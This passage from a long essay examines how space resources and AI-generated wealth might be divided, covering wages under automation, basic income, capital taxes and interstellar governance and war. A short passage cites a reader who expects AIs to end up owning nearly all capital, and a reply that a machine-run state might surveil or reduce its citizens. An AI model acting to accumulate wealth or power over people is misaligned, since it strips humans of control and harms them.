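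Jefferson's 19 years would be far too long for the leader in the table, which would grow more than 500,000-fold in that time. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computing, so it would end sooner if computing grew faster. The signatories decide what happens at each renewal, and constant renegotiation would make long-term investment hard. The greatest danger is that one party becomes so strong before an agreement expires that it no longer needs a new one. Everyone else would then be worse off than if they had insisted on permanent terms while they could.

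The most ambitious proposal is the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what the best future would be, and only then create it. In principle, everyone would take part in the reflection. Ord's figures imply that waiting 10,000 years would put only about one in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies out of range.

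The greater danger in waiting is that humanity might not survive it. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a century, a reflection of 10,000 years would have a 9.5% chance of ending in extinction, nearly 50,000 times the loss from the receding galaxies. Ord therefore puts safety first. Settling a few other worlds during the reflection might reduce the risk further, but it would also create new groups with their own ideas about when the reflection should end.

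The economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby aliens, objected to the whole idea of a pause in a 2021 blog post titled *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that humanity would need something close to a world government to stop every group that wants to leave, and that this government might get used to its power and never declare the reflection over. This seems to be the hardest problem for the proposal, because the pause is meant to prevent lock-in but would require an institution strong enough to cause it.

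### Dividing it up

If nobody is willing to wait, people could at least agree on who gets what. The simplest rule is equal shares. With eight billion people and 20 billion reachable galaxies, everyone alive would get two and a half galaxies.

Equal shares are hard to define in practice. MacAskill asks whether past and future generations should get something, whether digital people should, and whether owners may do whatever they like with a galaxy, including fill it with beings that suffer. If every new digital mind received a share, copying would shrink everyone else's, just as it would shrink the basic income that Shulman and Bostrom consider. If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humans after 33 days. If only people alive on a certain date received a share, everyone born later would depend on the owners' generosity.

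A few people could also end up owning most of the shares. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and did not know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers became extremely rich. Someone might likewise accept a year's wages for a galaxy that no one could reach for millions of years. Banning sales would prevent this, but it would also block the trades between people with different values that Moorhouse and MacAskill see as the best hope for the future.

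In an auction, resources would go to whoever was willing to pay most, and the money could go to everybody else. Auctions tend to put things in the hands of people who have a use for them. But somebody would first need the right to sell, which under Article II no state has, so governments would have to agree on a new treaty and on who receives the proceeds. (How to share income among people on Earth is a separate problem.)

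An auction would be hard to time. Before the industrial explosion, few buyers would take it seriously, and prices could be very low. When New Zealand auctioned radio frequencies in 1990, the winner paid only the second-highest bid, and one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6 because almost nobody had bid against it. After the explosion, the first mover could buy everything. By year 10 in the table, the leader could outbid its slow rival by more than 700 to one. Fixed-term leases would make a bad sale less permanent, provided that somebody could still evict the leaseholder when the lease ran out.

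Nearly all these schemes need an institution to keep records, inspect facilities and stop people who break the rules. The Moon Agreement's parties promised to create a regime for this, and similar proposals have followed. *Recursos minerais de asteroides* describes a proposal by Anna Marie Brennan, a researcher at the University of Waikato, for an independent international body to monitor asteroid mining. The body would check that miners met environmental and legal standards and help them exchange data. It would be modelled on the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining on the ocean floor outside national waters.

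The Seabed Authority is an imperfect model. It has existed since 1994, but by 2025 its members still had not agreed on rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without waiting for the Authority. A space authority would face the same difficulty with much more at stake, because the first country or company to exploit space resources would also be the most able to ignore it. The authority would have to be running, with the power to inspect factories and shut them down, before the leader grew too powerful to stop. It would also need limits on its own power, since whoever controlled it would decide who could leave Earth.

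## Would the wealth be shared?

People already have trouble sharing the Earth's resources. In a 2025 *Wired* interview with Hassabis, the journalist Steven Levy objected that the West has plenty and doesn't distribute it fairly. Hassabis agreed, but hoped radical abundance would make people less selfish because one person's gain would no longer be another's loss. As an example, he said free, clean energy would let desalination end water shortages. He also said the world after AGI would need new economic theories.

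A modern desalination plant uses three to four kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a cubic metre of fresh water. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 30 to 40 cents, out of a total of perhaps $1. Free electricity would cut the price by about a third, but somebody would still have to pay for the plant and the pipes.

Even if desalination costs $1 a cubic metre, the 50 litres a day that a person needs for drinking, cooking and washing would cost $18 a year. UN agencies estimate that about 2.1 billion people lack safe drinking water at home. Desalinating enough for all of them would cost $38 billion a year before delivery, or about 1.4% of what the world's governments spend on their armed forces. So expensive energy is not the main reason these people lack safe water. Flint, Michigan, is close to the Great Lakes, but its residents drank water contaminated with lead after officials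 changed the supply in 2014 to save money.

Hassabis's example works much better for farming. A tonne of wheat takes more than 1,000 cubic metres of water to grow and sells for a few hundred dollars, so nobody irrigates wheat with desalinated water at $1 a cubic metre. If robots built the desalination plants and energy cost almost nothing, countries might stop quarrelling over rivers such as the Nile. But cheap water wouldn't give anyone a reason to lay pipes to people who can't pay.

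### What happens to wages

Most adults live on wages, or depend on someone who does. The rest of a country's income goes mainly to the owners of *capital*, meaning buildings, tools, chips, robots and everything else besides labour that goes into production. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the owners' historical share at 20% to 40% of income in rich countries.

A small model can show how this might change. Suppose 100 people do the same work and ten of them also own all the machines, in equal shares. Their output is:

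Y = (0.3Kᵖ + 0.7Lᵖ)^(1/p)

Here K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of labour, and p measures how easily machines can replace workers. K and L both start at 1. An hour of work or machine time earns what one more hour of it would add to output. In the table, p is −1 when machines need workers and ½ when machines can replace them.

| | Output | Wage | Share of income from capital | Income share of the ten owners |
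|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 30% | 37% |
| *Machines need workers* | | | | |
| 10 times the machines | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4% | 14% |
| 100 times the machines | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 10% |
| *Machines can replace workers* | | | | |
| 10 times the machines | 2.7 | 1.6 | 58% | 62% |
| 100 times the machines | 13.7 | 3.7 | 81% | 83% |
| 10,000 times the machines | 943 | 31 | 98% | 98% |

When machines need workers, extra machines soon become nearly worthless and workers get almost all the benefit. When machines can replace workers, wages still rise, but owners' incomes rise much faster. With 100 times as many machines, a worker earns 3.7 times as much as before and an owner about 31 times as much. Labour's share of income can therefore collapse without anyone becoming poorer.

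But wages could also fall. Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour to run and cooks ten meals an hour, so each meal costs 50 cents to cook. A person who cooks one meal an hour could then earn at most 50 cents an hour, unless customers would pay extra for a human cook. That might be enough to live on if robots had made everything else equally cheap, but not if the cook had to rent a flat in London.

### Would the rich own everything?

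Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality grows until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past, because labour was scarce and adding machines made workers more valuable. As evidence, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But they think he will be right once machines can do all the work.

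Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house adds nothing to a robot factory's output. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might push the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

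Wealth inequality might then keep rising. Suppose two families start equally rich, but one earns a 10% annual return and reinvests four-fifths of it, while the other earns 8% and reinvests half. After a century, the first is 44 times as rich as the second. In the past, the poorer family's children could have caught up by working or founding a company. If AI did both better, they could not, and a family that spent its fortune would have no way to earn it back.

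Economists dispute several steps in this argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) challenges the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. He says the debate mixes up questions such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Depreciation matters a lot here. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. An owner whose chips earn 40% of their value a year therefore has to spend most of that on replacing them, but official figures for capital's share of income count the whole 40%.

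Others doubt that labour's share of income will vanish. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discusses a "relational" sector, where customers pay partly because a person does the work. For example, some people would rather talk to a barman than have a robot pour their drinks. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers this objection to the standard models, in which machines eventually outnumber people and account for nearly all income. For labour to keep 60% of income in an economy a thousand times as large, people would have to spend 60% of their budgets on one another's time, which is possible but seems a lot.

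Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more general case in Semafor's *Debatable*. He argues that as machines take over some tasks, people will shift to others where they still have a comparative advantage, meaning those where the machines' lead is smallest. This is true, but it guarantees only that people can find useful work, as the cook on 50 cents an hour can. He has stronger evidence about the present, citing early research by the AI company Anthropic that found the occupations most exposed to AI had slower hiring of young workers but no rise in unemployment.

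Some critics think Trammell and Patel are too optimistic. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they implicitly assume the world will go on supporting human life. A reader commenting on their essay expects AIs to end up owning the capital, because new kinds of wealth will appear quickly and AIs will know far more about them than human investors do. If so, the human share of wealth would fall to almost nothing, and today's billionaires would lose out along with everyone else.

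### Could governments just print the money?

In January 2026 Musk told people not to save for retirement, because AI would bring a "universal you-can-have-whatever-you-want income", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives*. He expected this to come mainly from falling prices. In July he told *The Economist* that governments wouldn't need higher taxes to pay for it. As Advanced Television summarises his argument, robots will push prices down, so governments can print money and hand it out without causing inflation.

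Musk's plan rests on a standard idea, although in the remarks PYMNTS quotes he inverts the ratio that sets prices, describing it as output to money instead of money to output. If people always hold money worth the same fraction of a year's output, and output doubles, the government can double the money supply without raising prices. If money is worth a fraction m of annual output and output grows by a fraction g, the new money can buy a fraction g × m ÷ (1 + g) of the new annual output. In the United States, m is now roughly three-quarters, counting bank deposits.

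| Growth in output | New money's share of output if m is 75% | If m is 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% a year | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 100% a year | 37.5% | 3.8% |

At the growth rates Binder thinks possible, then, printing money could pay for a very generous income. But the right-hand column is probably more realistic in such a boom. If robot factories doubled in value every year, people would keep as little as possible in the bank. Even so, if American output doubled from $30 trillion, 3.8% of the new total would come to about $6,600 for each American. (Commercial banks create most money today by lending, so the government would also have to claim that role for itself.)

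Without the new money, prices would halve and everyone's cash would buy twice as much. The cheques transfer that gain from people who hold cash to people who get cheques, much as a tax would, but they take little from people whose wealth is in shares and robots. And if output stopped growing, the government could no longer print money for the cheques without causing inflation, while the owners would still have the robots.

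Jang, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, would do nearly the opposite and let prices fall. The central bank would keep total spending on a steady path. If spending grew by 4% in a year when output doubled, prices would fall by almost half, and a pension of $20,000 would buy nearly twice as much. This shares the gains automatically with anyone who has a steady income, but it doesn't help someone who has lost their job and has no income.

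### What robots can't make more of

Musk and Hassabis mostly talk about things that robots could make more of, such as food, medicine, electricity and houses. But there is only one best beach in the world. If everyone became a thousand times as rich, it would still go to the highest bidder, at a thousand times the price. For goods like this, being rich matters less than being richer than other people. Status works the same way, because only one person in a hundred can be in the top 1%. So does political power, since one group can gain it only if others have less.

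Land in general is less scarce than it seems. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People who buy a house pay mostly for the building or the chance to live near other people. Worldwide, the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of income. But Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if robots and solar panels ever fill the available space, because factories would then be easy to copy but hard to find room for.

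This makes claims on space unusually important. Property in space, such as Mercury or a distant galaxy, is worth almost nothing today but could eventually be the only kind worth having. It would also be a good thing to tax, because taxing galaxies would not reduce their number, whereas taxing factories discourages people from building them. Taxes on natural resources can't raise much more than about 5% of income now, so they can't replace other taxes yet. But governments could already make any future title to resources in space taxable from the start, before those who would owe the tax are rich enough to prevent it.

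### Would governments still need people?

All of these remedies assume that governments will want to share the wealth. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AGI could deprive governments of tax revenue and workers of their bargaining power. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls, which come mostly from wages, supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A government that got its money from a few AI companies would have a strong reason to listen to those companies rather than to workers.

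*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns more broadly that if machines do the work, society will have less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power will be harder to remove. One account of history holds that democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise and strike. Workers replaced by machines would lose that leverage, and a government with robot soldiers wouldn't need to fear a mutiny.

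The oil states of the Persian Gulf provide some evidence. Qatar's rulers can fund the state without taxing anyone's income, and citizens can't vote them out, yet the rulers give citizens free health care and schooling. The economy depends mostly on foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and get far less. So the people whose labour matters most have done worse than the citizens. This counts against the simple form of the argument, although the citizens have received money and not political power.

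Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its government put much of the income into a fund now worth more than $350,000 per citizen. Perhaps countries with strong institutions can stay democratic when they no longer need their citizens' labour. Pensioners are another encouraging case, since democracies support them generously even though few of them work. But pensioners can vote and have grown children with jobs, and no democracy has yet faced an economy that needs hardly anyone's work.

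Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. As long as it does, they expect redistribution to get easier, because the state would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings so that they work hard. They also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause damage, even if nobody needs their work. They compare this to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit. The reader who expects AIs to own everything replies that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a state facing such threats would have good reason to watch its citizens closely or reduce their number. This reply is convincing, and it would be safer to keep people in charge of elections, courts and armies than to rely on their ability to cause damage.

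In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how little redistribution might be enough. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a 1% tax, shared equally, would give everyone ten times today's average income, and a ruling class would have to be extremely mean or indifferent to refuse it.

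### Comparing the remedies

Hassabis's company has begun to publish the economic thinking he asked for. Jacobs and Imas (2026) wrote *Economic Policy for AGI* for the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Hassabis helps to direct. The paper assesses eleven policies by how they would affect people's welfare, how they would affect people's *agency* (their say in what happens), how feasible they are, and how well they would hold up in different futures. These criteria are useful for judging the main proposals.

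In 2020, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become extraordinary. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely.

A clause might require a company to give away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion, far more than any has ever made, would give away about $250 billion, or $30 for each person on Earth. If its profits reached a fifth of world output, everyone would get about $1,000.

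The clause also does not cover profits that go to other companies. Trammell and Patel note that railway companies captured only a small part of the wealth that railways created, while most of that wealth went to people with goods to move. AI might likewise enrich mining companies and landowners who have not signed the clause.

Anthropic has made a related pledge of 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", with another 2% for each 50% by which the company outgrows a baseline, according to The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026). The fund might give money directly to some groups of people, but the terms could still change. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the first 5% would come to about $6 for each person alive.

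Under a basic income, the state sends everyone the same regular payment, whether or not they work. Bourne puts the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at $3.7 trillion a year, equal to half the federal budget. He adds that in American trials, recipients worked less and showed few lasting gains in mental health. Working less is a drawback today, but it would hardly matter if machines did the work.

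In the model in Nayebi's *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), AI profits could pay for a basic income worth 11% of national output, or about $10,000 per person in the United States, once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation. This would require no new taxes and would work even if AI created no new jobs. A government that took a larger share of the profits could afford the basic income sooner.

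Payments do not need to start now. Alex Bores, a New York politician, proposes an "AI Dividend" funded by a tax on AI use and public stakes in AI companies. It would begin automatically when certain economic triggers were met, which largely answers Bourne's complaint that it is too early for a basic income. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also ties its proposals to the amount of disruption. It proposes better unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%, and basic income, public investment funds or shared ownership if it goes far higher.

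A **negative income tax** pays the most to people who earn the least. Suppose the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 then gets $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 gets nothing. This costs much less than a basic income while most people have jobs, and it becomes a basic income if wages disappear. A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used AI agents to assess twenty-four policies under different levels of disruption and recommends building on a negative income tax.

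**Universal basic capital.** In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels want everyone to own part of the technology, so that their income grows with its profits. The Korea Times' *The promise and peril of AGI* (2026) argues that broad access to AI would not by itself prevent a dangerous concentration of wealth and power, and proposes a similar "universal basic share". If a public fund owned a fifth of a country's capital, its share of national income would rise from 7% to 19% as capital's share rose from 35% to 95%, without any new law.

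The fund could still shrink relative to private wealth. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and the fund pays out everything it earns, while private owners reinvest half of what they earn. After 25 years, the fund's share of the capital would fall from 20% to just over 2%. To keep its share, the fund must reinvest as large a fraction of its earnings as private owners do or keep getting new capital. People might also sell their stakes cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers.

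Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund every year since 1982, so a scheme of this kind can last. But politicians can cut such a dividend unless people own the shares themselves. In 2016 the governor roughly halved Alaska's payment because the state was short of money.

Trammell and Patel think a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the very rich, would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality from growing. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones. Any tax that reduces saving would slow an economy that grows by building more machines, but they think slower growth is worth accepting if equality matters.

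Their main worry is that capital would leave. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a country with lower taxes needs about a decade to double the capital there. At 100% a year, doubling it takes a year at most. Robot factories also wouldn't need local workers, so they could move almost anywhere, including into space. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a company's home government would still have to supervise it there and could presumably tax it, but the company might move its headquarters to a more accommodating country.

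The table applies Jacobs and Imas's tests to these five remedies. The judgements are rough, and they are not Jacobs and Imas's own.

| Remedy | Welfare | Agency | Feasibility | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Small unless profits are vast | Donors or trustees decide | High, since it needs only a promise | Low, since profits may go elsewhere |
| Basic income | A floor for everyone | Depends on voters keeping power | Expensive while most people work | Good if the state can tax capital |
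| Negative income tax | A floor for low earners | The same | Cheaper at first | The same |
| Universal basic capital | Small at first, then grows | High if people control their shares | Someone must give up or buy the shares | Good if people can't sell and the fund reinvests |
| Global capital tax | Depends on how governments spend it | Limits the power of the very rich | Low, since most countries must join | Weak if capital can escape |

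These policies work best together. A negative income tax could start soon and protect people while they still earn wages, and a public fund could grow alongside it. Neither would be safe for long without some way to tax capital wherever it goes.

### Countries without AI companies

Most of these proposals would help only the citizens of rich countries. Bores's dividend is for Americans, and in October 2026 Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, as Mint's *Safety net cue* reports. But nearly all the people whose work AI might replace live elsewhere.

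For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers, who became much more productive once they got modern equipment. As Trammell and Patel report, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this advantage disappears when machines can replace labour. Each country's income then depends on how much capital it starts with.

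Suppose one country has an average income of $40,000 that grows at 2% a year, and another has $4,000 that grows at 5%. The poorer country catches up in about eighty years. If full automation makes both economies grow at 30%, the poorer one passes $40,000 in under nine years, but its income stays at a tenth of the richer one's. Its people might reasonably prefer this to eighty years of catching up, provided they own the machines. If foreigners own the machines and wages fall, growth may do little for the people who live there.

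Natural resources wouldn't close the gap, because they bring in so little of the world's income and foreigners own much of what poor countries have (about half in South Africa's case). Poor countries also can't easily pay for a basic income. According to the newspaper Mint, giving ₹1,000 a month (about $11) to every Indian adult too poor to pay income tax would cost more than ₹11 trillion a year, or around 3% of India's output. Mint suggests instead giving citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned companies and state-aided startups. That would spread ownership within India but wouldn't give Indians a stake in the foreign companies that may earn most of the profits.

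Korinek's (2026) Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI*, treats global distribution as the hardest case. There is no world government to collect the tax, and voters in rich countries have never been very generous to foreigners. In 2024 rich countries gave about $210 billion in aid, a third of 1% of their income. If their economies grew a thousandfold and they gave the same fraction, aid would come to about $30,000 a year for each person in the rest of the world. That would end poverty as we know it, but the people receiving it could do nothing if the donors stopped.

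### A moon of your own

Patel summarised his essay with Trammell as a warning that the descendants of today's most patient AI investors might control all the galaxies. Some people in Silicon Valley now worry that they have only a few years to get rich before falling into a "permanent underclass". Alexander answered them in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026.

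Alexander thinks that AI will probably either kill everyone or make everyone rich, with only a "tiny shoreline" of possible futures in which a few oligarchs take everything. Even then, he expects ordinary people to be fine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander says the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. If Amodei owned one galaxy of 100 billion stars, a tenth of them would be enough to give everyone alive a whole star.

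Alexander is joking about the moon, but his advice is serious. He argues that if these are the last years in which people can get rich, they are also the last in which people can change how things turn out. He thinks future historians will study our time closely, and that well-off readers should want those historians to find that they did something better than secure a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

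His argument works well against the fear of missing out, since someone with a moon has little reason to envy someone with a galaxy, but it is much weaker as an answer to inequality. The moon is a gift from an owner who could have refused, and one rich man's pledge does not bind his heirs or other rich people. People who depend on such gifts, however rich, may also have no say in the laws they live under.

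*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which everyone receives a claim on space but some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by our standards. The scenario presents this as an acceptable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. The paper argues that inequality grows in this way only because people can sell their claims, and that whoever designs the system could forbid it. If people could lease their galaxies for fixed terms but not sell them, they would keep some of the benefits of trade, and anyone who made a bad deal, or their children, would eventually get the galaxy back.

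## Could settlements light-years apart be governed and kept at peace?

A lease on a distant galaxy is worth something only if somebody can enforce it. A radio message takes between three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so a government on Earth could just about supervise people there. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and the reply takes just as long. Under known physics, no technology could shorten the wait.

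| Distance from Earth | Wait for an answer | From the start of a revolt to the arrival of troops at 80% of light speed | Warning of a missile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 8.5 years | 9.6 years | 6 months |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 225 years | 11 years |
| Width of the Milky Way (100,000 light-years) | 200,000 years | 225,000 years | 11,000 years |
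| Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | 5.6 million years | 280,000 years |

A shared court could still work at the distance of the nearest star. Australian colonists appealed to the Privy Council in London when letters took months by ship. An appeal from the nearest star would take at least eight and a half years, and each request for more evidence would add as long again. At a hundred light-years, judges would wait at least two centuries for the answer to a question. Local courts would have to settle anything urgent, and local officials would have to decide which orders from home still made sense. Spanish officials in the Americas used the formula "I obey but do not comply" to set aside the king's instructions while still acknowledging his authority.

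Elections would work even less well. If candidates' speeches had to reach every voter within fifty light-years, and the votes had to come back, one election would take a century. The winner's first law would reach the furthest voters fifty years after that.

Trade in goods would mostly stop. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes about 125 million kilowatt-hours, or $12.5 million of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and stopping it costs more. Settlers could nearly always make the goods themselves for less. They could still trade designs, discoveries and music by radio, but someone who sold a design to a buyer a hundred light-years away would wait 200 years for the money. At 3% interest, the buyer would owe about 370 times the original price. The bargains between people with different values that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for would therefore be much easier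 to strike before anyone left.

Treaties depend on timely news. British and American diplomats signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, but two weeks later their armies, which hadn't heard about it, fought the Battle of New Orleans. Arms control between stars would have the same problem. If a settlement at the nearest star doubled its industry every year, that industry would grow nineteen-fold while the light from its factories travelled to inspectors on Earth. By the time troops arrived to punish a violation, its industry would be more than 700 times as large as when it broke the treaty, unless a shortage of starlight had already limited its growth.

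So no capital could run an interstellar state the way governments run countries. Settlements would have to govern themselves or be governed by something that travelled with them.

### War or empire

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space makes disaster more likely. His book is mostly about the solar system, and its central argument runs roughly as follows:

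1. Anyone who can move large objects around the solar system can use them as weapons.
2. People on different worlds will drift apart politically, culturally and eventually biologically.
3. If those worlds are independent, they will be heavily armed rivals and will probably fight.
4. If one power controls space instead, it can dominate everybody, including people on Earth.
5. Large-scale expansion therefore leads to war or empire, and people should put it off and make Earth safer first.

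The first premise is strong, because a company that can push a one-kilometre asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. At 20 kilometres a second, the asteroid would hit with the energy of about 67,000 megatons of TNT, more than ten times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

The last step is the weakest, because it leaves out unions of self-governing members. Deudney described such a union in an earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), where he argued that the early United States was neither an anarchy nor an empire. He could reply that the American states were neighbours that traded constantly and met in one capital, and still fought a civil war. Peter McCluskey, a blogger who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, complains in *Book review* (2023) that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that staying at home would turn out better.

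Distance also weakens the first premise. A forum essay, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, quotes Deudney conceding that beam weapons might hit targets across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles do on Earth, but not in the outer solar system or beyond.

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing as Phil Torres, had already applied a similar pessimism to the stars in a 2018 article. Torres relied on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a common ruler would fight even if most of them wanted peace, because each would fear that the others might strike first. The argument has four premises:

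1. Settlers will redesign themselves and evolve, until settlements differ in species, technology and values.
2. Settlements that differ so much, and take so long to exchange messages, will not trust each other.
3. No ruler could police them over such distances.
4. Weapons will be powerful enough for a surprise attack to destroy a whole settlement.

Each settlement then has reason to arm, and perhaps to attack first. Torres concluded that every second of delay in colonising space is desirable, which reverses Bostrom's argument.

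The fourth premise is the weakest because it is hard to reconcile with the third. If settlements are too far apart to police, they may also be too far apart to attack. Both premises can hold only if destroying a distant settlement is much easier than governing it. That is often true on Earth, where a country can quickly destroy a city it couldn't govern, but anyone making this argument would need to show that it is also true of targets light-years away.

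Torres's argument also requires settlements to have a motive for war. Countries quarrel over borders, trade and resources, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war. Settlements around neighbouring stars might be more like Bolivia and Bhutan than like France and Germany. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed. He worries more that people will take such arguments seriously enough to delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

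### Does the attacker have the advantage?

Strategists disagree even about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit around Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more manoeuvrable spacecraft and better tracking all favour the attacker. An article in The Space Review applies the ideas of the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz and concludes that defence is the stronger form of war in space too. There is little in either work about war between stars.

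The AI researcher Beren Millidge has considered a war between two civilisations that each command all the energy of a galaxy. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, illustrates his analysis with the example of Andromeda attacking the Milky Way. The attacker could use lasers, missiles travelling at close to light speed, or an invasion fleet.

A laser beam arrives without warning. If Andromeda's stars together powered a beam of 10³⁵ watts, it could deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in a few milliseconds. (Wiblin says microseconds, but that doesn't match his own figures.) The attackers would see their target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a planet would be by then, but not where a habitat would be if it kept changing course at random.

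Missiles can look for targets on the way and steer. But they are slower than light, so the defenders might see them coming thousands of years ahead, and would only need to push each one slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to carry fuel for braking, as Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do. Millidge, quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), considers having to slow down to be the ships' fundamental weakness. Their exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years while they braked.

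Millidge concludes that a prepared defender should win, or at least survive. To prepare, the defender would take its stars apart for fuel and scatter its people among billions of moving habitats. It would also watch for enemy replicators and hide enough weapons to hit back after a surprise attack.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but disputes several steps. Its main objection is that laser beams spread. The radius of the spot is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would produce a spot here 29 million kilometres in radius, far too faint to destroy anything. Narrowing the spot to the size of Earth would take a mirror, or an array of mirrors working as one, about 4.5 million kilometres wide. That is difficult but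 much smaller than a Dyson swarm. (The critique asks for an array at least a thousand times wider than its own formula gives for infrared light.)

It also says that deflecting a missile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is a lot of energy. But a million-tonne missile at 90% of light speed carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still have used a million times as much energy as the defender.

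The most damaging objection is that Millidge assumes two equal and fully developed sides. A new settlement might instead face an older neighbour that has a complete Dyson swarm and is only a few light-years away, rather than millions. From the nearest star, the same 1,000-kilometre mirror would focus a laser beam to a spot only about 50 kilometres in radius. If the neighbour turned a third of a Sun-like star's output into laser light, the beam could deliver enough energy to boil away Earth's oceans in half a minute.

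Even a Dyson swarm would be vulnerable. Such a beam could vaporise all the metal in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm in about three hours, if it could scan every collector and the collectors absorbed the light. Habitats that could change course would be harder to hit than mirrors in fixed orbits. The attackers would aim using information four years old, and the beam would take another four years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second during that time could be hundreds of thousands of kilometres from where they expected it.

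So defence probably has the advantage between galaxies, while settlers at neighbouring stars could do each other terrible damage, at least until they had scattered. They might still keep the peace, because survivors could see where the beam came from and fire back. The attacker would also gain very little, since it couldn't bring the other star home. Wiblin notes that these considerations wouldn't deter an attacker who hated the other side enough to accept any loss. They might not deter a frightened attacker either.

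### A disaster that reaches everyone

Spreading out protects people from local disasters such as asteroid strikes, but other disasters might spread from star to star. Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that a galactic civilisation would almost certainly cause such a disaster eventually.

His main examples are strange matter, vacuum decay and self-replicating machines built to kill. *Strange matter* is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. *Vacuum decay* could happen if empty space is not in its most stable state. A small region that fell into a more stable state would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with no warning and no possible defence.

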